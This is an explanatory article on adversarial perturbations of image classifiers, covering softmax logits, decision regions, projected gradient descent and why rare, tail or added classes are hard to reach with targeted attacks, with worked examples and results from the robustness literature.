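# Why rare and added classes are hard to reach by perturbing a classifier's input

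## What it means for a perturbation to reach a class

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a computer file, one label from a fixed list of classes. Neural networks classify ordinary inputs well, but a change too small for a person to notice can switch the label. Researchers call the change a perturbation and the changed input an adversarial example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) credits two groups working independently in 2013 with an effective method for finding such examples.

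Much of the research on perturbations examines whether an attacker can make a classifier give a wrong label. Whether the attacker can choose that label is a separate question, because perturbed inputs tend to land in a few classes. A class that has few training examples or was added later may hardly come up at all. Judging whether an attack can reach such a class requires some knowledge of how the network assigns labels and what the attack searches for.

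### From an input to a label

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. The later layers produce a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. To compute a class's logit, the network multiplies each feature by the class's weight for that feature and adds up the results, often with a constant. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) treats a class's weights as its prototype, so the logit measures how similar the features are to it. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

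The softmax function converts the logits into positive shares that add up to 1. If class k has logit zₖ, its share, the softmax confidence, is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over all classes. Take a classifier with three classes:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Softmax confidence after adding 5 to every logit | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
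| Softmax confidence after doubling every logit | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number, so only differences between logits matter. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) expresses the same fact by writing each logit as the logarithm of its softmax confidence plus a constant that all classes share.

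Doubling the logits changes the shares, but cat still has the largest one. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point out that multiplying all logits by any positive number preserves their order and therefore every predicted label. A multiplier near zero makes the shares almost equal, and a very large one gives the leading class nearly all of the total. Two models can therefore agree on every label and still differ widely in confidence, so a softmax confidence of 0.016 for ship does not by itself mean that the ship class is far from the input.

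The meaning of "logits" varies between papers. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses the word for the output of softmax rather than its input.

### Decision regions and the perturbation budget

The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. Together the regions cover every possible input, including inputs that show nothing. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network's average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%. The region for "3" therefore contains many inputs that are not threes, and a region may be large without coming near any real photograph.

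An attacker who could change the input without limit could simply swap in a picture of something else. Attacks therefore work within a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, measured by a stated norm. Three norms are common for images:

- the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images;
- the L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ.

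A class t is within reach of an input x at budget ε if some perturbation δ, no larger than ε, puts x + δ inside the decision region of t. An attack succeeds when the logit margin, the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, becomes positive. In the table above, the margin is −1 for dog and −2 for ship. The size of the margin is a poor guide to distance across models, because doubling the logits doubles the margin without moving any boundary. Distance also depends on how fast the margin changes as the input moves.

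### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack starts from an input in one class, the source class, and succeeds only if the classifier outputs a different, chosen class, the target class. For attacks that use a model's scores, *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) writes the targeted goal as minimising the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score. When the scores are logits, this amount is the logit margin with its sign reversed.

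Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. Wei and colleagues explain that an untargeted attack only has to lower the confidence in the original class, whereas a targeted attack has to raise the target above every other class. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the same reason. Geometry also supports this. The target's region is only part of the space outside the source's region, so its nearest point can never be closer than the nearest point with any wrong label.

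A universal attack uses the same perturbation for many inputs, so it cannot adapt the perturbation to each image.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects each logit. In a black-box attack, the attacker may be able to send queries and read back scores or labels, or may have no access at all before the attack. An attacker who lacks access can use a transfer attack, building adversarial examples on a surrogate model they can inspect and then trying them on the real model, which *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) calls the victim model.

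### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the common way to measure robustness. A targeted version works as follows.

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute a loss, a number that is low when the network gives the target class a high confidence, and its gradient, which states for each pixel whether raising the pixel raises or lowers the loss.
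3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, bring it back to the nearest allowed point. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then start again from other random points.

One step of a targeted attack is xᵢ₊₁ = Π[xᵢ − α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, t))], where L is the loss for target t, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input, α is the step size and Π is the projection. An untargeted attack replaces t with the true class and the minus sign with a plus, so that the loss for the true class rises.

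PGD follows the gradient, so it can stop at a local optimum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Because these runs raised the loss on the true class, they are good evidence about untargeted attacks but weaker evidence about whether PGD can reach one particular class, where the loss may also provide almost no gradient.

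### Three things people call a rare class

"Rare" can mean that a class had few training examples or that the model seldom predicts it. Researchers call classes with few training examples tail classes and those with many head classes. An added class is an output that the developers attached after the first training, or an extra output meant to catch invalid inputs.

A class can easily be all three at once. If a developer adds an output and trains it on a handful of examples, the model will probably seldom predict it. But each can also occur without the others. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) trained five networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with equal numbers of images in every class, and still found large gaps between classes in recall, the share of a class's images that the model labels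 correctly. Conversely, *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs* (2023) cites findings that some tail classes do better than head classes.

A classifier can favor some classes even before training. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, prove that a network's design, including its depth and activation functions, can lead it to give all inputs the same label while its weights are still random. The other classes are then rare in its predictions, regardless of how many training examples they have. How much of this preference remains after training is a separate question.

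A low number of training examples is therefore only a reason to suspect that a class is hard to reach. An added class needs separate treatment because it may have many examples, but they were introduced after the rest of the network had largely stopped changing.

### Out of a class and into it

How easily a perturbation pushes inputs out of a class is a different quantity from how easily it pushes other inputs into that class, and for some purposes only one of them matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

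To separate leaving a class from reaching one, researchers tabulate success by source and target. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a study of a classifier for 24 types of radio signal, defines A(s,t) as the share of inputs from source class s that end in target class t. The row for s shows how well inputs leave that class for chosen targets, and the column for t shows how well inputs from other classes reach it. The average of a column, weighted by the number of inputs from each source, is the target success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs not already in the target class that end in it within the perturbation budget.

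In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tried to turn each of 10,000 MNIST test images into each of the other nine digits by setting chosen pixels, up to 14.5% of the image, to full brightness. Ones and sevens were easy to turn into other digits but very hard to produce, while zeros and eights were the reverse. Differences in region size could explain this pattern, because inputs easily leave a small region and seldom enter it, but they don't explain the results for nines, which were easy in both directions.

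How hard a class is to leave does not predict how hard it is to reach, or the reverse. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) found that under one-pixel attacks on one network, NiN, class 9 was both hard to leave and hard to reach. On another network, AllConv, class 9 was hard to leave, but class 2 was the hard one to reach.

The robustness of one class depends partly on the others, since an image pushed out of one class has to land in another. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that on CIFAR-10, cats (class 3) are the most vulnerable class partly because of how the network handles dogs (class 5). The experiment lowered the weight that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness from 6 to 0.5 for dogs alone. The share of cat images that kept their label under attack rose from 26.2% to 33.6%,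 and the share for dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%.

A low success rate in pushing inputs out of a class does not establish robustness if the class is rare or if the model hardly recognises it in clean images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) makes this point about models that compare images of the same place over time. If the model almost never labels the class correctly before the attack, there are few correct labels for the attack to change.

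### When a targeted attack fails

A class is reachable from an input if some perturbation within the budget makes the classifier predict that class. A single successful attack proves this. An attack can fail either because no such perturbation exists or because the search missed it, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

The MNIST experiment shows how large the second effect can be. Brightening pixels produced the chosen digit in 97.1% of attempts. When Papernot and colleagues attacked the same network by darkening pixels, on a smaller set of 9,000 attempts, success fell to 64.7%. The table of digits comes from the brightening attack, which can add ink but not remove it. Because a one has little ink, some of the difficulty the table shows in making ones may come from the method rather than the region.

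Papernot and colleagues found that for harder pairs of digits, the attack needed more changes to leave the source class, but about the same number to get from there to the target. They connect this with the network's greater confidence in some source classes. That helps explain why sources differ, but not why targets do, because the network is equally confident about a given zero whether the attacker wants a one or an eight.

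An attack can also fail because it gets bad information about the classifier. Dashtbani and colleagues propose a defence that multiplies the logits by a random factor before releasing the scores. As in the table above, the label stays the same and no decision region moves, yet the defence improved robustness to Square Attack, a strong black-box method that relies on scores, by up to 80%. They acknowledge that it does nothing against attacks that use only labels. They also attacked an older defence that distorts scores to steer the attacker in the wrong direction. Reversing direction after a run of failed steps raised the attack's success by more than 35%, which shows that the earlier failures were due to the distorted scores and not to the distance to another class.

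Whether an attack succeeds also depends on which class it targets. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, tries only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two photographs on which all of AutoAttack failed, but an attack succeeded by targeting the class ranked 18th for one photograph and 52nd for the other. On the radio classifier, universal perturbations sent signals mostly into one class whatever the intended target. PGD, which computes a new perturbation for each signal, was far better at reaching chosen classes.

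Some classes may still be genuinely hard to reach. Even with PGD, some radio classes were much easier targets than others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a 95.3% success rate for "bicycle" and 14.6% for "road" on the same CIFAR-100 network, and "road" stayed below 27% on all five networks tested. The paper's explanation is that some classes depend on features, such as colour, that adversarial examples do not easily reproduce. This may well be right, but the paper used the same method each time, building its examples on a surrogate, so the agreement across five networks could equally reflect a weakness of the method.

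Formal verification can sometimes prove that no perturbation within the budget works, though NIST notes that it is computationally demanding. A less demanding check is to enlarge the budget until the attacker could replace the input with a real image that the model already assigns to the target class. The class is then certainly reachable, so if an attack still fails, the attack is faulty. This check can't establish whether the class is reachable within a smaller budget. It also requires at least one input that the model assigns to the class, and there may be no such input available if the model never predicts that class.

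## Measuring which classes a model favours

An attacker whose budget is large enough to swap in a real image can reach the target class only if the model assigns some image to that class. Counting the model's predictions shows whether it does, and how unevenly it assigns labels to other inputs. Researchers count predictions on four kinds of input: a test set with the same number of images from every class, noise and unrelated images, images that an untargeted attack has pushed into a wrong class, and images that a targeted attack has tried to push into each of the other classes. The counts often disagree, so a class that the model rarely predicts on one kind of input may be common on another.

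### Summarising a count

Every count gives each class a share of the predictions. The share of the top k classes is the sum of the k largest shares. It is easy to read but ignores how the remaining predictions fall. The effective number of classes uses all the shares:

effective number = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of class k, and the negated sum is the entropy of the shares. A class with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The effective number is 10 if a model spreads its predictions evenly over ten classes, and 1 if it gives every input the same label.

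Suppose 70% of a ten-class model's predictions go to one class, 20% to another, and 1.25% to each of the other eight. The top class has a share of 0.70, and the top two together have 0.90. The entropy is 0.70 × 0.357 + 0.20 × 1.609 + 8 × 0.0125 × 4.382 = 1.010, and exp(1.010) is about 2.7. The predictions are therefore as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over 2.7 classes.

Neither summary shows which classes the model favours, and both barely change when the model stops predicting a small class. If the model in the example stopped predicting one of the eight small classes and the most-predicted class gained that share, the effective number would fall only from 2.7 to 2.6. Judging a particular target therefore also requires that target's own share. If the model never predicts a class on n independent inputs, the class's true share could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence,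 or 0.3% for 1,000 images.

### Counts on a balanced test set

When a test set has the same number of images in every class, a perfect model predicts every class equally often, so any unevenness in the predictions comes from the model. On an unbalanced test set, the number of predictions for each class would reflect both the model's bias and the number of images in each class.

The number of images a model assigns to a class includes both images of that class and images of other classes that it mistakes for it. The total doesn't show how many of each there are. If a class has 100 test images and 100 predictions, the model may have classified them all correctly, or it may have missed 60 of them and wrongly assigned 60 other images to the class. The wrongly assigned images are more informative for an attacker because they show which class the model chooses for doubtful inputs.

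*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) found that one class received most of the errors made by networks that label the ground in hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light for each pixel. The networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses inputs already perturbed by an attack. They mistook several classes for "meadows" on one dataset and for "grapes untrained" on another. Bare soil accounted for a disproportionate share of the inputs mislabelled as meadows, so much of the bias towards meadows came from one neighbouring class and would not help an attacker starting from a different one.

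Counting the test images that a model assigns to each class covers only ordinary inputs. A perturbation moves an image to where no ordinary image lies, so a class that the model never predicts on the test set may still have a region that begins just beyond the test images.

### Counts on noise and unrelated images

Most possible inputs resemble nothing in the training data, yet the classifier has to label them all. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, explain why the outcome can be lopsided. Most classifiers estimate the probability of each class y given the input x, which by Bayes' rule is

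p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

The factor p(y) is the frequency of the class, so it raises the probability of common classes. Dividing by p(x) removes all information about how unusual the input is. Even if x is extremely unlikely under every class, the formula still favours the least unlikely one, often with high confidence. The three statisticians argue that a few classes can cover most of the input space in this way, almost arbitrarily. They illustrate this with measurements of three species of iris. Two standard classifiers drew sensible boundaries in the region containing the measured flowers, but elsewhere one assigned nearly the whole plane to a single species and the other produced an infinite strip between two half-planes.

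Random noise is an easy way to test how a classifier labels inputs unlike its training data. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) fed a digit classifier one million images of random pixels and averaged the images assigned to each digit. Matching real test digits to these averages gave the right label 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the labels the network gives to noise partly reflect the shapes of digits. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the averages did not resemble the classes.

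In other networks, one class dominates. *What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) reports that a ten-class network labelled nearly all noise images "bird", and that the result held after retraining from new random weights and with other architectures. A network trained only on cats and dogs labelled every noise image a cat. It also labelled most pictures of other things as cats, except horses, 72.5% of which it labelled as dogs. A network can therefore favour one class on noise and another on unrelated images, so a report should state exactly which inputs it used.

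*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) measured how networks' answers changed as noise increased. At a moderate level of noise, the accuracy of GoogLeNet, an image network of the time, fell from 81.7% to 34.0%, while people's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%. At heavy noise, GoogLeNet and an older network, AlexNet, answered "bottle" almost every time, so the entropy of their answers was close to zero and the effective number of classes was close to 1. The favoured classes usually differed between networks and between kinds of distortion.

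These counts describe inputs that an attacker with a small perturbation budget never reaches. If the classifier never assigns noise to the target class, that class may occupy little of the input space far from the data, but its region can still pass close to real photographs.

### Certainty or a constant guess

Two findings about unfamiliar inputs seem to contradict each other. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network gives some class a probability close to 1 when the input is far enough from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs move toward the best constant guess, which is the prediction that would give the lowest training loss if the network ignored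 its input. After training on balanced classes, that guess gives every class the same probability.

The proof concerns networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network cuts the input space into a finite number of pieces, and within each piece every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiply an input x by an ever larger number α. The resulting points run along a straight line away from the origin, and because the pieces are convex and finite in number, the line eventually enters one piece and never leaves it. From then on, the logit of class k is

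α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ

where vₖ holds the slopes for class k in that piece and aₖ is the constant. The gap between two logits now grows in proportion to α, and the softmax confidence of the class with the largest ⟨vₖ, x⟩ approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in the piece, which is hard to imagine failing in a normally trained network.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so an image cannot be multiplied without limit. For random images, they found that the median multiplier needed to reach 99.9% confidence ranged from 1.5 for a digit classifier to 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. After they returned the multiplied images to the permitted brightness range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

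Kang and colleagues studied milder changes. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or related data, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs. They measured how unfamiliar the new data was by how easily a simple separate model could tell it from the training data. The more unfamiliar the data, the closer the networks' predictions came to the constant guess. Unfamiliar inputs also produced smaller features in the networks' later layers. Each layer multiplies its features by weights and adds a constant, so when the features shrink, the constants determine the output. In trained networks, the constants together produced an output close to the best constant guess.

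Both effects appear in a small example with two classes. Let s be the size of the features, and suppose the head class has logit 2 + 0.1s and the tail class has logit 0.3s.

| Feature size s | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head logit | 2 | 2.1 | 3 | 7 |
| Tail logit | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 15 |
| Softmax confidence in head | 0.881 | 0.858 | 0.500 | 0.0003 |

The head class wins when the features are small because of its constant, but the tail class's logit rises faster, so the tail class wins when they are very large, with confidence approaching 1. Unfamiliar photographs tend to shrink the features, and multiplying the input by a huge number enlarges them, so the drift belongs to the small-feature end of the table and the theorem to the large-feature end. When the features are very large, which class wins depends on the direction of the input, and training frequency does not determine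 it.

Measurements on noise that stays within the normal brightness range fall between the two. Hein and colleagues blurred and stretched their noise images, then searched within an L∞ distance of 0.3 of each one for the input with the highest confidence. The table gives the average confidence in the predicted class.

| Network trained on | Its own test images | Noise | Noise after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
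| MNIST (digits) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

Noise lowers the confidence of all four networks, as expected from the drift, though on MNIST and CIFAR-10 confidence stays far above the 10% of an even split. The average also depends heavily on the network and on how the noise is generated. Hendrycks and Gimpel had measured 91% on noise with their own digit network. The last column shows that the average confidence on random inputs does not limit the confidence a search can find near them.

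The constant guess matters for rare classes because of the loss that most classifiers train on, the cross-entropy. If a fraction πₖ of the training examples belongs to class k, a constant prediction q has an average loss of −Σₖ πₖ ln qₖ, which is lowest when qₖ = πₖ. The best constant guess is therefore the list of class frequencies. With 900, 90 and 10 training examples in three classes, it is 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. In logits, the largest class leads the smallest by the logarithm of the imbalance ratio, the number of examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest: ln 90, or about 4.5. A network that falls back on this guess will label every such input as the largest class, and the smallest will never appear in the count. (Frequency also affects the boundary between classes on familiar inputs, which is a separate matter.)

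This is a deduction from the formula, because Kang and colleagues varied how unfamiliar the inputs were but did not vary how unequal the classes were. They did show that changing the constant guess changes which answer the network favours. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, which was 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. The network abstained more often as they added more noise to the images.

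The drift does not explain every collapse. The classes that networks favoured in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* did not match the category frequencies in the training data. In the network that called all noise "bird", bird did not have the largest constant in the last layer, and the part of the logits that comes from the features was not small. The drift is even less reliable for predicting the results of attacks. When Kang and colleagues perturbed digits with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the whole perturbation budget in a single gradient step, the features grew instead of shrinking and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. A head class that the model favours on noise is therefore not necessarily the class it predicts for perturbed images.

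### Where untargeted attacks end

One can measure which classes a model favours by running an untargeted attack and counting how often each wrong label appears. Wei and colleagues ran such an attack on MNIST in 2018, using FGSM with an L∞ budget of 0.2, and about 90% of their attempts succeeded. Adding up their results by final label shows that 30% of the successful attacks ended in 8, 24% in 5, 19% in 2 and only 1.3% in 6. The top three classes together account for 73%, and the effective number of classes is about 6.5.

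The total does not show the large differences between sources. For example, 69.1% of the zeros became fives, and 52.4% of the ones became eights. If the attacker can choose the starting image, the average over all sources may be of little help in finding the best one.

The classes a model favours also depend on the budget. One image of a 1 kept its label at a budget of 0.05, became a 7 at 0.1 and an 8 at 0.2. *Almost for Free* (2026) reports the same instability on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack alters images with a small filter that the attacker optimises in advance. At a small budget, 39.1% of successful attacks ended in "window screen", whereas an even spread would put 0.1% in each class. At a larger budget, the most common class was "swing" at 20.1%, and the two budgets shared none of their five most common classes. Because the attack uses one filter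 for many images, this concentration may arise partly because a shared perturbation tends to send a large share of all images into one class, called a dominant label.

If untargeted attacks rarely end in a class, that is only weak evidence that the class is hard to reach. For example, if the nearest point labelled B is at distance 1.0 from every image and the nearest point labelled C is at distance 1.1, an untargeted attack that stops at the first wrong label will always end in B, even though C is only 10% farther away.

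### Source-by-target tables

The source-by-target table from the previous section directly tests each class as a target, if every cell uses the same attack and budget. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) removes images that the model already assigns to the target before attacking. The number of pairs to test rises quickly with the number of classes, from 90 for ten classes to 999,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which is why studies of large models usually report a handful of targets.

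The 2015 experiment by Papernot and colleagues produced an early table of this kind. They repeated the experiment on three sets of 10,000 digits, making 270,000 attempts in all, and successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. Pairs differed mainly in how hard it was to leave the source class, as the previous section described. Because 97.1% of attempts succeeded, most success rates in a table at one budget are close to 100% and differ little.

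To separate them, the researchers reran the attack with nine limits on the share of pixels it could change, from 0.3% to 38.3%. For each pair of source s and target t, they combined the average change ε with the success rate τ into a hardness score:

H(s,t) = ∫ ε(s,t,τ) dτ

The score is high if attacks succeed only after large changes to the input. It makes sense when all pairs end at a similar success rate, as they nearly did here. If no attack ever reaches a class, the success rate τ stays at zero, so the integral is also zero and the class would appear to be the easiest target. Anyone testing a rare class should therefore report the success rate at each budget.

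Wei and colleagues applied the same family of attacks to MNIST, with a limit of 15% of the pixels, and got very different results. Sevens became nines in 20.8% of attempts, while nines became sevens in 94.4%. The two digits look alike, but resemblance is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the gap. The attack only brightens pixels, but that cannot explain the gap either, because brightening could close the top of a seven into a loop but could not erase the loop of a nine. Resemblance may still matter in general. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) found that source and target images were slightly more similar in successful attacks on all 12 multimodal models it tested, including GPT-5.5, but it presents this only as a correlation.

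Setting their targeted results beside the untargeted ones shows how little one count may say about the other.

| Digit | Share of successful untargeted attacks that ended in it | Average success when it was the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 19.6% |
| 5 | 24.0% | 19.6% |
| 6 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 7 | 5.7% | 38.6% |
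| 8 | 30.0% | 47.9% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 15.7% |

Untargeted attacks ended in class 5 about five times as often as in class 3, but class 3 was more than twice as easy to reach with a targeted attack. The comparison is imperfect because the untargeted attack changed every pixel a little, while the targeted one changed a few pixels completely. In both columns, classes 2 and 8 are easy to reach and class 6 is hard.

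MNIST has similar numbers of every digit, so rarity explains almost none of these differences. A class can be hard to reach even after balanced training, so a low success rate on a tail class does not by itself show that the imbalance caused it. Comparing that rate with the rate for the same class in a network trained on balanced data would help show whether it did.

The difficulty of reaching a digit also varies with the network and the attack. Papernot and colleagues found zeros easy to produce, whereas zero was the hardest target in the 2018 table. Average success across targets was about 26% in that table, compared with 97.1% in the earlier study, so the network, the details of the attack or both must differ enough to affect the results. Wei and colleagues also found that the ranking changed as they trained their own network for longer. The easiest target was 8 after one pass through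 the training data, but the easiest were 2, 3 and 8 after ten passes and 2, 4 and 5 after thirty. Halving or doubling the number of features also changed the ranking, though less. A single table therefore describes one trained network under one attack, and a claim about a class needs several training runs.

The order of difficulty varied little between networks in the more recent *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, which tested five target classes on each of five CIFAR-100 networks. On every network, "bicycle" was the easiest target and "road" the hardest, with "cup" second hardest at 63.7% to 79.9%. But the attack always built its perturbations on the same surrogate, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The stable order may come from either CLIP or the networks under attack. Running PGD directly on those networks, with a separate perturbation for each image, would help distinguish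 the two explanations.

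## How unequal training data shrink a class's region

When a classifier learns from many examples of one class and few of another, it tends to place the boundary between them closer to the rare class. Inputs from the common class then need a larger change to cross into the rare class, while inputs from the rare class need a smaller change to leave it. In simple statistical models, the size of this shift follows exactly from the class frequencies. Neural networks behave this way only partly, because they can often fit every training example and their training stops after a limited time.

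### The frequency term in each score

Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule, introduced in the previous section, into a sum:

ln p(y | x) = ln p(x | y) + ln p(y) − ln p(x)

The first term on the right measures how well the input fits the class, and the second depends only on how common the class is. The third is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. Training with the cross-entropy loss pushes a network's logits towards ln p(y | x), apart from a constant that all classes share, so the logits end up including the frequency term. If a head class has 100 times as many examples as a tail class, this term gives it a lead of ln 100, or about 4.6, on every input.

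Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues show in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2021) that subtracting ln p(y) from ideal logits gives the classifier with the lowest balanced error, the average of the individual classes' error rates. That classifier does not depend on the class frequencies, so ln p(y) is exactly what the imbalance added. In a real network the lead may not be 4.6. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) points out that correcting by class frequencies assumes the network has learned the true probabilities, and it estimates the term from the network's own predictions instead.

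### Two classes on a line

Suppose each input is a single number. Inputs from the common class follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those from the rare class follow one with mean 4 and the same spread, and the common class is r times as frequent. At input x, the score of the common class exceeds that of the rare class by

(x − 4)²/2 − x²/2 + ln r = 8 − 4x + ln r

The scores are equal at x = 2 + (ln r)/4. With equal frequencies, the boundary is halfway between the means. With a ratio of 100, it moves by ln(100)/4 = 1.15, so it lies 3.15 from the common mean and 0.85 from the rare one.

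The table also shows what an attacker could achieve with a perturbation budget of 1. Both success rates exclude inputs that were already in the target class.

| Frequency ratio | Distance from common mean to boundary | Distance from rare mean to boundary | Error on rare class, no attack | Attack success, common to rare | Attack success, rare to common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 14% | 14% |
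| 10 | 2.58 | 1.42 | 7.7% | 5.3% | 28% |
| 100 | 3.15 | 0.85 | 19.8% | 1.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 3.73 | 0.27 | 39.2% | 0.3% | 62% |

At a frequency ratio of 100, attacks out of the rare class succeed about three times as often as with equal frequencies, and attacks into it succeed about a ninth as often. The distances change far less than the success rates. Even at a ratio of 1,000, the distance from the common mean has not doubled, so an attacker with a somewhat larger budget could still reach the rare class from most inputs.

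With the shifted boundary, the classifier mislabels 20% of rare-class inputs but makes fewer errors overall, because almost all inputs come from the common class. It mislabels about 0.3% of all inputs, compared with 2.3% if the boundary were at the midpoint.

For means a distance d apart, the shift is (ln r)/d, so it is larger when the classes are closer together. If the means were 8 apart, a ratio of 100 would move the boundary by only 0.58. If they were 2 apart, the boundary would move by 2.30, past the rare mean, and the classifier would mislabel most rare inputs. A tail class's region therefore shrinks most on the side facing the head classes it resembles. For an attacker, a head class that looks like the target may be a worse starting point than the resemblance suggests.

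### How training pushes the tail down

In a network, the frequency term builds up through many small updates. For one training example, let pₖ be the softmax confidence in class k. Each step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss raises the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − pₖ and lowers every other class's logit in proportion to its own pₖ.

Suppose a network is trained on 100 examples of a head class and one example of a tail class, and starts at 50% confidence in each class. The head examples together push the tail logit down by 100 × 0.5 = 50, and the tail example pushes it up by 0.5. If the features could not distinguish the two classes, these pushes would balance when 100p = 1 − p, where p is the confidence in the tail class. This gives p = 1/101, the tail class's frequency in the data. Useful features let the network raise the tail logit on tail examples and lower it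 on head examples. But the downward pushes act most strongly on inputs that resemble head examples, and a targeted attack on a tail class usually starts from such an input.

Tail classes also often have shorter weight vectors in the last layer. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) writes a class's logit as the product of the weight vector's length, the feature vector's length and the cosine of the angle between them, plus a constant. A class with a short weight vector therefore needs features that point more directly along it. Suppose a head class and a tail class have weight vectors at right angles, and the head's is twice as long. Without the constants, the boundary between them lies 63° from the head's vector and 27° from the tail's, instead of 45° from each.

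Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) found in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* that, after ordinary training, classes with more training examples have longer weight vectors. When they fine-tuned the last layer on equal numbers of examples from every class, the lengths became more similar.

This pattern depends on the training method. Menon and colleagues trained the same type of network on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, using two optimisers (rules for turning gradients into weight updates). With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, weight length closely followed class frequency. With Adam, length was unrelated to frequency, or rarer classes even had longer weight vectors, although the balanced error was about the same. A tester therefore can't conclude from a long weight vector that a class is easy to reach,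 since the angles, constants and features also matter.

### When tail classes merge

With enough imbalance, the weight vectors of several tail classes can become identical. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) call this minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They predicted it from a simplified network in which the optimiser freely chooses each training example's features, subject to limits on the features' average size and on the size of the weights. When classes are balanced, the weight vectors in the best solution have equal length and are as far apart as possible, which for ten classes is about 96° between any two.

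As the imbalance ratio rises, the angles between the tail classes' vectors shrink. In numerical solutions, they reach zero at a finite ratio, but the proof covers only the limit as the ratio goes to infinity. Fang and colleagues explain that head examples account for most of the loss at high ratios, so minimizing the loss means using the limited weights and features to separate the head classes from one another rather than the tail classes.

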